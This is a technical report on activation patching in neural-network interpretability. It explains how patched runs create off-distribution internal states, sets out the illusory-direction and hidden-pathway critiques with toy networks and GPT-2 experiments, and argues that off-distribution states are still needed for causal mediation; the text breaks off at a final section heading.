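# Off-Distribution Activations in Activation Patching and What Patched Results Can Still Show

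## What activation patching does and why it produces internal states no input produces

Activation patching is a method for working out how a trained neural network arrives at its output. An experimenter runs the network on one input and stores some of its activations, the numbers it computes internally, then runs it on a second input and overwrites the corresponding activations partway through with the stored ones. If the output changes, the overwritten part influenced it. The method is widely used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to trace a network's behaviour to particular internal parts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. Researchers have used it to look for the parts of language models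 that recall facts, do arithmetic and reproduce gender bias.

Observing a network can show that an activation is high whenever a prompt names a woman, but not whether any later part of the network uses that activation. Patching tests this by replacing the activation with one from a run on a different input. The patched run then contains activations from two inputs, a combination that usually no single input would produce. During training, the network encountered only states that inputs do produce.

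### One experiment on one sentence

The standard demonstration uses GPT-2 small, a transformer language model released in 2019. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. At each token position it keeps a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Twelve layers then read the residual stream in turn and add their outputs to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the initial encoding and all the outputs added so far. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The model computes its logits for the next token from the final vector at the last position.

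In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model performs a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", and the obvious wrong one is "John". The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of about 3.5 makes the right name roughly 33 times as probable as the wrong one (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). The subtraction also cancels whatever raises the logits of names in general, so the result measures the model's preference between these two.

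*PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of interpretability techniques for non-experts, describes a patching experiment as using two prompts and three forward passes. The clean run uses the prompt above, and the experimenter stores its activations. The corrupted run uses a prompt with one word changed, so that the second half reads "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" and the right answer becomes "John". The measure is "Mary" minus "John" in every run. Suppose it is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run.

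For the patched run the model starts on the corrupted prompt. The experimenter picks a site, for instance the residual stream at the start of layer 5 at the position of the changed name, and replaces the vector there with its counterpart from the clean run. The model computes everything after that as usual. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is denoising, and the result is how far the logit difference climbs back. Experimenters often put it on a scale:

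(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean logit difference. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. In this example, a patched logit difference of 0 scores 0.5, but a patch could also get that score by merely removing the model's preference between the two names.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda ran this experiment on a nearly identical sentence, at every layer and position. In the early layers, only the position of the changed name mattered, and patching in the clean vector there was enough to restore the clean answer. During layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position of the prompt, where it stayed through the final layer. Patches before the changed name could not change the answer, because activations in GPT-2 small depend only on the current and earlier positions, and the two runs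 are identical up to that name.

The picture agrees with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced, a set of 26 attention heads that accounts for most of the model's performance on this task. Heads in layers 7 and 8, which they named S-Inhibition Heads, send the last position a signal about which name to avoid. Name Mover Heads in later layers then copy the remaining name into the output. Nanda cautions that the sweep alone shows where the information about the repeated name sits, but not what the model computes from it. The same results would fit a model that carried the name "John" itself to the last position and only there worked out that "John" was a repeat. The sweep also doesn't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because that is true of both prompts.

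### Noising, and smaller patches

An experimenter can also run the copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see which patches break the right answer. This is noising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give both directions a compact notation. Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one, M(a) the activation that component M has on input a, and Y(x, m) the output when the model runs on input x with M set to the value m. Then:

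- denoising measures Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- noising measures Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The two are not mirror images. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a small imaginary circuit in which a part C depends on two earlier parts, A and B. If C works only when A and B both carry the clean signal, denoising A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, whereas noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C works when at least one of them carries the signal, the results swap: denoising either part restores the behaviour, and noising either part alone leaves it intact. Denoising therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising whether it is necessary to maintain it. (Ablation is a relative of noising that overwrites a component with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, in place of an activation from a matched prompt.)

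Experimenters also choose how much to replace. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with something coarse, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, and then narrowing down to single heads or MLP layers, and further to single neurons. But a network need not store a concept in any one neuron. Much evidence suggests that models represent many features as directions in activation space, spread across a large number of neurons at once, and to test that idea researchers use subspace patching. For a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, the formula is:

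patched = target + (p_source − p_target) v

The target is the activation in the run being patched, the source is the activation from the other run, and p_target and p_source are their components along v. The patch replaces the target's component along v with the source's and does not change the target in any direction perpendicular to v. For example, if the target is (2, 5), the source is (7, 1) and v points along the first axis, the patched vector is (7, 5).

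*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions such as v by gradient descent. The researcher first writes a hypothesis as a small program with named variables. In one of the paper's examples, a network receives two pairs of objects and must report whether the pairs stand in the same relation, both equal or both unequal. The hypothesis is that the network computes whether the first pair is equal and whether the second pair is equal, then compares the answers.

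DAS takes a layer of the network and rotates its coordinates. It assigns some of the rotated coordinates to the variable "left pair equal", replaces their values with those from a source input, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It also makes the same substitution in the program. If the input is (A, A, B, B) and the left pair of the source input is unequal, the program's answer flips from true to false, and the network's answer should flip too. When the two answers differ, DAS adjusts the rotation but leaves the network's weights unchanged.

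Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the network gives the output that the program predicts. On the equality task, Geiger and colleagues reached 100% in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, while the best brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached 60%. But the training objective scores only the final output, so it doesn't limit how strange the patched vector can be. Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It raised the accuracy only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took the result as a check that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, but it is just as much a sign that a search over a large enough space will find something that raises the accuracy.

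### Unnatural vectors and unnatural combinations

In this report, natural activations are those that occur on real inputs without intervention. Activations in a patched run can differ from natural ones in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

Sometimes the patched vector is one that no input produces. Subspace patches can do this because they assemble a vector from two others, and patching single neurons does the same along the neuron axes. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes of activation to an activation from one of them. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy case in which all natural vectors have entries of 0 or 1. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the natural vector (0, 0, 1, 0) yields (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which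 has a negative entry that no natural vector has. Grant and colleagues also point to cruder interventions that multiply the strength of a feature by as much as fifteen.

In other cases, the patched vector did occur on a real prompt, but the rest of the run comes from a different one. This happens when an experimenter replaces the whole output of an attention head with its output on another prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that this mixing is unavoidable in transformers because every component has a bypass. The residual stream carries the work of earlier layers past the component, and the other heads in its layer add their own outputs. The patch changes what one head contributes and leaves the bypass on the original input. The next layer then reads a sum that is part clean and part corrupted, so the residual stream can hold a vector that no input produces.

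Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this mismatch with pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the names in the opening clause, "Mary and John" in one and "John and Mary" in the other. John is the giver in both, so the right answer is "Mary", which GPT-2 small almost always prefers. The researchers copied the entire residual stream vector at the last position, just after layer 8, from one run into the other. In 54.8% of cases the model then preferred "John", an answer that neither prompt would have produced on its own. The likely reason is that the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads largely encodes whether to avoid the first name or the second. That signal was correct for the prompt it came from, but in the patched run the Name Mover Heads applied it to a prompt with the names reversed.

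This state is clearly off-distribution, but the experiment still provides evidence about the position signal because it makes that signal conflict with the rest of the run.

A combination of neuron values can also be abnormal when each value is normal on its own. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified language models so that certain interventions drive 128 neurons together while each neuron stays within the range it covers on real prompts. Checking the neurons one by one would not reveal the problem. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) describes the general case for two sites, A and B, where A feeds into B. Patching A makes the network recompute B, but patching B leaves A at its old value, so the pair ends up in a combination that the connection between them would not have produced.

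### Why the most natural patches teach the least

Patching the residual stream at every position at once avoids internal states that no input produces. Later layers read only from the residual stream, so nothing from the corrupted run affects them, and the model produces the same activations and output as in the clean run. But this is true at whichever layer the patch is made, so a sweep over layers would show complete recovery everywhere and could not tell the layers apart. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives this as the reason for patching the residual stream only at the last token before the model makes its choice: propagation along the stream "makes all-position patching uninformative".

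A similar thing happens at the very end of a network. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports patches on Mamba-130M, a language model that carries earlier text forward in a running state instead of using attention. Replacing the last layer's output at the position where the model's answer appears recovered the clean score exactly (1.000 on the scale above), but this was bound to happen because no further computation follows. The same patch one layer earlier is informative because a whole block of the network still has to process the clean vector together with conflicting states that the corrupted text left at all the other positions. Recovery was nearly complete there as well, which is evidence that the patched vector held most of what the answer needed.

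In the sentence about Mary and John, the effect of patching the changed name's position depends on the layer. A patch at the start of layer 0 puts the clean word back, so what follows is the clean run. By the start of layer 5, the attention heads at the six tokens after the name ("gave a bottle of milk to") have had the chance to read the corrupted name in layers 0 to 4, and the vectors at those positions keep whatever the heads took from it. The patched run therefore has "John" at one position and possible traces of "Mary" at the next six. Because of this mixture, the layer 5 patch can test whether the information has already moved to later positions, which the layer 0 patch cannot.

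Patching only one of the model's 144 heads isolates that head, while almost everything around it still comes from the other prompt. Patching only one direction within the head's output isolates a single feature, but the resulting vector may then be unnatural too. Each narrowing separates one possible cause from more of the others and also mixes the two runs at a finer grain. Closely matched prompts reduce this trade-off because the runs differ less, but they cannot remove it, since identical runs would leave nothing to patch.

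### Why mixing coordinates leads outside the natural set

Grant and colleagues use elementary geometry to show when patching produces an unnatural vector. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the rightmost point of the disc is (r, 0) and the topmost is (0, r). Patching the first neuron's value from the rightmost point into the topmost gives (r, r). This point's distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% further out than the edge of the disc. Less extreme choices may stay inside. In general, patching the first coordinate of a source (u₁, u₂) into a target (v₁, v₂) gives (u₁, v₂), which lies outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² exceeds r².

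They also prove a general result that covers shapes other than a disc. A set of vectors is patch-closed if swapping any selection of coordinates between any two of its members gives another member. The theorem is that a non-empty set is patch-closed exactly when it is the product of its coordinate ranges, meaning that it contains every vector formed by choosing each coordinate freely from the values that coordinate takes in the set.

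If the set already contains every combination of allowed values, it is patch-closed, because a swap can only produce another such combination. For the converse, we assume the set is patch-closed and choose any combination of allowed values. Because each value is allowed, some member of the set has the value we need at each coordinate. We start with a member that has the right first coordinate and copy in the second coordinate from a member that has the right one. The result is still in the set because the set is patch-closed. We do the same for the third coordinate and so on to the last. Every result stays in the set, and the final one is the combination we chose, so the set contains all combinations.

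If the value of one activation coordinate restricts the values that the others can take, some patch leads outside the natural set. Among convex sets, those without dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this, which rules out balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes. A set with gaps can also avoid it, for example the four corners of an upright square.

Whether a set is patch-closed can depend on the choice of axes. A tilted box becomes patch-closed if we rotate the coordinates to line up with its sides, but no rotation makes a disc patch-closed. DAS learns a rotation, so in principle it could find suitable axes where they exist, but its standard objective doesn't favour them.

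The argument also extends from the neurons of one vector to the components of a whole run if we treat the outputs of every component up to some layer, at every position, as one long vector. Replacing the output of one head in that layer is then a coordinate patch that changes a block of numbers instead of a single number, and the proof still holds. Natural runs would be closed under such patches only if each head's output could occur alongside every possible combination of outputs from the other components. Heads that read the same sentence do not vary that independently. If one of them responds to a repeated "John", others that respond to repeated names will tend to respond too.

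The theorem guarantees that patching some pair of natural vectors in some choice of coordinates produces a vector outside the natural set. It does not establish how often this happens in a typical experiment or how far outside the vector falls. The excess may also have no effect on a later layer's output, if it lies in a direction that layer does not use.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists off-distribution hidden states among the main risks of patching. Such states can undermine the inference from the patched run to the natural mechanism, the computation by which the model produces its behaviour on real inputs. Liu and Chen observe that researchers routinely make this inference, and that it assumes the model could plausibly be in the patched state. Grant and colleagues call that assumption fundamental and often untested. If it fails,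 the patch may have worked through the mechanism the researcher hoped to find, or through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations and affects the output only under an intervention. Both would give the same logit difference, so that measurement alone cannot show which one produced the effect.

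## The case that a patch can succeed through a mechanism the model does not use

The argument in its present form comes from Makelov and colleagues, who showed in November 2023 how a subspace patch can produce the output a researcher predicted without acting on the mechanism the researcher meant to test. A patch along a direction works only if two conditions hold. The two prompts must differ along the direction, or the patch replaces a number with nearly the same number. The rest of the network must also respond to changes along the direction, or the replacement has no effect on the output. A direction that the network uses to carry a feature meets both conditions, but so can a direction that combines two others that play no part in the behaviour.

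One of these is a disconnected direction. It differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the network reads it, so setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. The other is a dormant direction. It takes almost the same value on every real input, so patching natural values along it does almost nothing, but some value outside that narrow range would change the output. Adding the two and rescaling to length 1 gives what Makelov and colleagues call an illusory direction:

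v_illusory = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Suppose the source and the target differ by d along the disconnected direction and not at all along the dormant one. Their components along v_illusory then differ by d/√2. The patch multiplies v_illusory by this difference and adds the result to the target, which moves the target by d/2 along each of the two original directions. The movement along the disconnected direction has no effect, but the movement along the dormant direction takes the activation to a value that real inputs do not produce and changes the output through a hidden pathway.

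The push is largest when the two directions have equal weights. With weights cos α and sin α, the push is d cos α sin α, which peaks at 45 degrees. If a search that rewards only the change in output finds such a pair of directions, it will therefore favour equal weights.

### A network with three hidden units

The smallest example in the paper is a linear network that takes a number x and returns it. Its three hidden units hold h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also holds x but is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input, but raising it by 1 would raise the output by 2.

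If the target is x = 1 and the source is x′ = 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which correctly matches the source's output. Patching the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching the second unit replaces 0 with 0, so the output also stays at 1.

We now patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The target's component along this direction is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2. Multiplying the direction by that difference gives (2, 2, 0), and adding this to the target gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as after the patch to the third unit. But the third unit is still 1, and the other 4 comes from the second unit, which is 0 on every input the network can receive.

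For any x and x′, the patched vector is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′. Interchange intervention accuracy would therefore be 100%, and testing more inputs would not expose the problem. Patching the first two units together, as a plane instead of a single direction, exposes it. The patched vector is then (5, 0, 1) and the output is 1, because each unit receives its own natural value and nothing passes from one to the other.

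Makelov and colleagues discuss a weakness in their example. If we rotate the coordinates so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 is one of the axes, that axis carries the whole signal from input to output, and we can choose the other two so that one is disconnected and the other dormant. The original third unit is then a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes. In a linear network, neither set of axes is more correct than the other, so which direction is illusory depends on which axes we use.

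They answer that a real model is divided into attention heads and MLP layers. The corresponding rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP layer with activations elsewhere in the model, and there is a good deal of evidence that heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work. The charge of illusion therefore assumes that heads and MLP layers are the right units for explaining the model.

### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

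An MLP layer in GPT-2 small expands the 768 numbers it reads from the residual stream into the activations of 3,072 neurons, then maps these back to 768 numbers with a matrix called W_out. W_out therefore sends at least three quarters of the neuron space (2,304 dimensions) to zero. This null space leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an illusory direction in the layer 8 MLP, using the indirect object identification task. This MLP sits between the S-Inhibition Heads, which signal which of the two names to avoid, and the Name Mover Heads, which act on that signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it in the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction among the MLP's neurons, at the last position, that appeared to carry the order of the names. They also searched for such a direction in the residual stream just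 after layer 8, where the signal has to pass.

Each test used the name-order pairs described earlier, so a successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not appear in the DAS training data. The main measure was the percentage fall in the logit difference, where 0% means no change and more than 100% means the preference reversed on average. The second measure was the share of patches that made the model prefer the wrong name.

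| What the patch replaced | MLP, fall in logit difference | MLP, wrong name preferred | Residual stream, fall in logit difference | Residual stream, wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the site | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

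In the MLP, replacing the values of all 3,072 neurons slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing a single direction among them removed almost half of the logit difference. The same thing happens in the toy network, for the same reason. Replacing the whole layer gives both the disconnected and dormant parts their natural values, so the disconnected part cannot change the dormant one.

Other measurements fit this explanation. The null-space part of the direction has no effect on its own, but removing it cut the effect of the patch from 46.7% to 13.5%. The two parts of the direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the even mixture that the algebra predicts. Activations from the two name orders differed much more along the null-space part than along the rest. The layer's output normally varied only weakly with name order along the direction to which the Name Mover Heads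 are most sensitive, but the patch made it vary strongly and with the opposite sign.

In the most informative check, the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, scaled so that its output had the usual size, and ran DAS on the random neurons. They then added the change that the patch made in the random layer's output to the output of the real layer. This lowered the logit difference even more than the direction from the trained layer had. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the direction must owe its effect to the layer's position between trained heads that send the signal and trained heads that use it. Geiger and colleagues had tested DAS on entirely random networks, which could not have revealed this problem.

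A flip rate of 4.2% is low. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, treat it as a failure to find any relevant structure, and they reject the word "illusion" altogether. Makelov and colleagues answer the point about size by noting that four heads write the position signal and three others mainly read it, so a single component would rarely flip the answer alone. Three components with effects of this size would flip it reliably. Their answer is reasonable, and a researcher who ranked components by their effect on the logit difference would have put this layer in the circuit. But the experiment does not show an illusory patch controlling the model's answer in this task.

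### Two directions that cancel

The figures could also mean that the MLP does handle name order, in two directions whose contributions normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Grant and colleagues give the example of an output h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every real input and so never affect the result. A target of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and a source of (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1. The patched output matches the source's even though h₃ and h₄, which normally determine it, have not changed.

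Mathematically, this is the same situation in different coordinates, because the sum and the difference of a disconnected and a dormant direction form a cancelling pair. So the question is which description of the layer is more plausible. Makelov and colleagues think that strong features with almost exactly opposite effects are unlikely to be common, and the result with random weights suggests that the direction needs no learned function. Grant and colleagues also consider balanced directions unlikely in practical models. But language models do contain entire attention heads that partly oppose each other, and Makelov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out the cancelling account for any particular layer.

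### A direction that passes the same tests

The residual stream results in the table look quite different. Patching the learned direction had a large effect, as did patching it without its null-space part and replacing the whole vector. "Null-space" has a looser meaning here, since every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can affect later computation. The researchers instead used the directions that don't affect where three Name Mover Heads attend. Other heads can read those directions, which may be why patching them alone still had a small effect.

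They also calculated, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts these heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, where 1 means identical and two random directions would score around 0.03. The S-Inhibition Heads were the only heads whose output along the learned direction depended on name order, as Wang and colleagues' circuit predicts. These results are evidence about which heads write the signal and which heads read it, and the final logit difference cannot provide that evidence.

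The contrast remained with more dimensions. With 100 directions at each site, the MLP patch lowered the logit difference by 62% and the residual stream patch lowered it by 190%. The researchers then split each direction into its null-space part and the remainder, and patched all 200 resulting directions together. The MLP effect fell to 17%, while the residual stream effect was 200%.

In the conference version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues attribute the success to the residual stream being a bottleneck. Everything that earlier layers have computed at that position passes through it, so no earlier component can send the signal around the patch, as can happen when the patch is in an MLP. They recommend searching in such bottlenecks. But the hidden layer of the toy network is also a bottleneck, and the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 succeeds there through a mechanism the model does not use.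 The independent checks on the heads are stronger evidence for the residual stream direction than its location is.

### Recalled facts and edited weights

The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that the model recalled correctly, covering eight kinds of relation. For each pair, they used DAS to choose a direction that would make the model give the other fact's answer, then patched an MLP layer along that direction at the last token of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower".

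The patches very often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the null-space part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part and about 0.4 with the part that can affect the output. The pattern is stronger here than in the name task, because the patched model gave the new answer.

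The result also bears on ROME, a model-editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. ROME overwrites a fact by adding a rank-1 matrix abᵀ, where a and b are vectors, to W_out in one MLP layer. Hase and colleagues later found that such edits can work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. That was puzzling if a successful edit shows where the fact is stored.

Makelov and colleagues explain it by comparing what an edit and a patch add to the layer's output. Let u_A be the neuron activations on the original prompt and u_B those on the other prompt. At the patched token:

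- a patch along v adds ((u_B − u_A) · v) W_out v
- a rank-1 edit adds (b · u_A) a

If we set a to everything the patch adds, and choose b so that b · u_A = 1, the two additions are identical. So every patch along one direction of an MLP's neurons has a rank-1 edit with the same effect at that token. The edit is permanent and also acts at every other token, but in the experiments this barely changed the model's answers.

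The researchers also started from ROME edits and looked for directions that would reproduce them. No ordinary patch could match the edits, because its direction has length 1, which limits how much it can add. They therefore used a variant that drops the length limit and replaces the source activation with zero. In layers 20 to 35, this variant closely approximated ROME. They scored success from the probability of the new answer, with 1 meaning certainty. When they removed the null-space part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001.

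An edit is supposed to change the model, so using a dormant pathway is not a flaw in ROME. But a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact. The evidence for the equivalence is limited because the comparison measured the edited answer and the overall disturbance to the model, but not whether related facts changed consistently.

### Why the pattern may be common

Makelov and colleagues found illusory directions in only two settings but expect them in many more. Their argument applies to any MLP layer that takes no part in a task but lies between two components that do. The earlier component writes a feature into the residual stream along some direction and the later one reads it from there, so the signal bypasses the MLP. Circuits in language models often have this structure, with a few active components separated by several layers.

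A suitable dormant direction is easy to find in such a layer. W_out maps 3,072 dimensions onto all 768 output dimensions, so some combination of neurons can write exactly the direction that the later component reads. If the layer plays no part in the task, that combination should hardly vary with the feature.

The disconnected direction is harder to establish. The MLP neurons receive the feature from the residual stream, but their nonlinear function might destroy it. The researchers tested how much information survives in GPT-2 small. They used linear regression to predict an activation's component along random residual-stream directions from the MLP neurons alone, which explained 71% of the variance on average. They also added or subtracted a small vector in the residual stream and trained a classifier on the neurons to tell which they had done. It was right 83% of the time when the vector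 was a thousandth of the usual activation size, and 99.6% of the time at a tenth. A further analysis suggested that the information also survives in the null-space of W_out, where activations can differ between prompts without affecting the output.

If this is right, almost every MLP between two communicating components contains a direction that appears to carry the feature. All those layers are unlikely to be involved in the task, so at least some of the directions must be illusory. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common, but they don't consider them illusions.

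The argument shows that a search could find a mechanism the model does not use, but not how often researchers' patches rely on one, which depends on where they search and what they optimise. Makelov and colleagues report that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, and Liu and Chen later found very few successful patches of a related kind in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models.

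### Averages can also open a hidden pathway

DAS searches for whatever direction changes the output, but a patch can also succeed through a mechanism the model does not use when there is no search. Grant and colleagues constructed such a case in November 2025. It takes the mean-difference patch described earlier, which produced a negative entry, and adds a small network that reads the patched vector.

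A vector of four numbers, h, feeds three units. Each is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. Class A has two natural vectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with a mean of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Class B also has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with a mean of (0, 0, 1, 0.5). To turn B into A, the patch adds the difference between the means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

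| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, case 1: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, case 2: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches flip the class from B to A. In case 1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural vectors. Unit 3 subtracts h₄, so the unnatural h₄ value of −0.5 raises its input. A researcher who saw only the flipped class would wrongly conclude that the patch had supplied what the network uses to recognise class A. In case 2, unit 3 stays off and the score comes from unit 1, which is also active on a natural class A vector.

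To confirm that the patch depends on unnatural activations, Grant and colleagues project the patched vector onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural vectors. Here the hull is the line segment between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). At the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are 0 and the class returns to B. They conclude that the divergence produced the original effect.

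The test is less convincing than the example. The projection happens to land exactly on the mean of class A, and the network does not assign even that point to class A. It is the only point on the segment with a score of 0, since a small step towards one end activates unit 1 and a small step towards the other activates unit 2.

The test also rejects case 2, because both patched vectors project to the same point. But in case 2 the three units hold (0.25, 0, 0), the same values they hold for the natural vector (1, 0, 1, 0), so anything that reads only these units would behave as it does on a real class A input. Switching off unit 3 does separate the cases, since the score falls from 0.5 to 0 in case 1 and stays at 0.25 in case 2. The evidence for a hidden pathway in case 1 therefore doesn't depend on the projection, which doesn't distinguish patches that use such a pathway from patches that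 don't.

### Changes that appear only in another context

A hidden pathway can also alter the network's behaviour in ways that the experiment does not reveal. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes: effects of a patch that are absent in some contexts and present in others. They demonstrate one by extending the same network with a third class, C, and a number c that stands for the context. The network now computes three scores and chooses the highest, with ties going to the earlier letter:

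- A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B = 0.25
- C = unit 3 + c − 1

After the case 1 patch, unit 3 holds 0.5 and the other two hold 0. A and B both score 0.25, so A wins the tie, and C scores c − 0.5. The network outputs A, as the researcher intended, until c passes 0.75, after which it outputs C.

On natural vectors unit 3 is 0, so the score for C is only c − 1. For either class B vector, that score must exceed 0.25 for the network to answer C, so c must be above 1.25. The threshold is the same for (1, 0, 1, 0) and is 1.5 for (0, 1, 1, 0). Grant and colleagues say only that no natural vector would lead to C while c is below 1, but with their weights this holds for any c below 1.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, patching therefore produces an answer that no natural vector produces.

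If a researcher kept c below 0.75, they would record a success every time for the case 1 patch. The case 2 patch doesn't have this hidden change, because its threshold is the natural 1.25. Repeating the experiment with c at 1 would reveal the difference, but in a language model the context is all the surrounding text, and nobody can test a patch in every possible context.

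## The case that leaving the natural distribution is not in itself a fault

The network with three hidden units also provides the best argument that leaving the natural distribution is not in itself a fault. On every real input x its hidden vector is (x, 0, x), so the first and third units always hold the same number. Recording activations and outputs, even on a million inputs, could not show which of the two the output depends on. To find out, an experimenter has to make them differ, as the earlier patches did. Changing the third unit, to give (1, 0, 5), changed the output, and changing the first, to give (5, 0, 1), did not, so the output depends on the third unit. Both patched states had to be off-distribution, because no input makes the two units differ.

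The same reasoning applies to larger networks. If some real input produces the whole state that a patch creates, the rest of the run is the same as it would be on that input. This happens when an experimenter patches the residual stream at every position. To learn how later layers respond when two things normally vary together but one changes without the other, the experimenter needs a state that no real input produces. So being off-distribution is not enough to discredit a patch. The patch that correctly identified the third unit was also off-distribution.

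### Mediation requires mixed runs

Causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues applied to gender bias in language models in 2020, measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third, the mediator. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define its quantities for neural networks. Suppose the input changes from x to x′, and let M and Y have the same meaning as in the formulas for denoising and noising, with M as the mediator. Then:

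- total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)
- indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x)
- direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x)

The indirect effect is the part of the input's effect that passes through the mediator, and the direct effect is the part that does not. Both require a run in which the input and the mediator's value come from different examples. Such a run is an activation patch, so the definition of mediation includes these mixed states.

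For the three-unit network, with x = 1 and x′ = 5, the effects are:

| Mediator | Total effect | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Third unit | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Geiger and colleagues call a hidden vector a complete mediator if its indirect effect equals the total effect. The third unit meets this condition and the first does not, as we would hope. But the illusory direction, which works through the dormant second unit, also meets it. Mediation analysis gives a good reason to create off-distribution states, but the indirect and total effects do not show whether a patch worked through the natural mechanism.

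### Natural values in unnatural combinations

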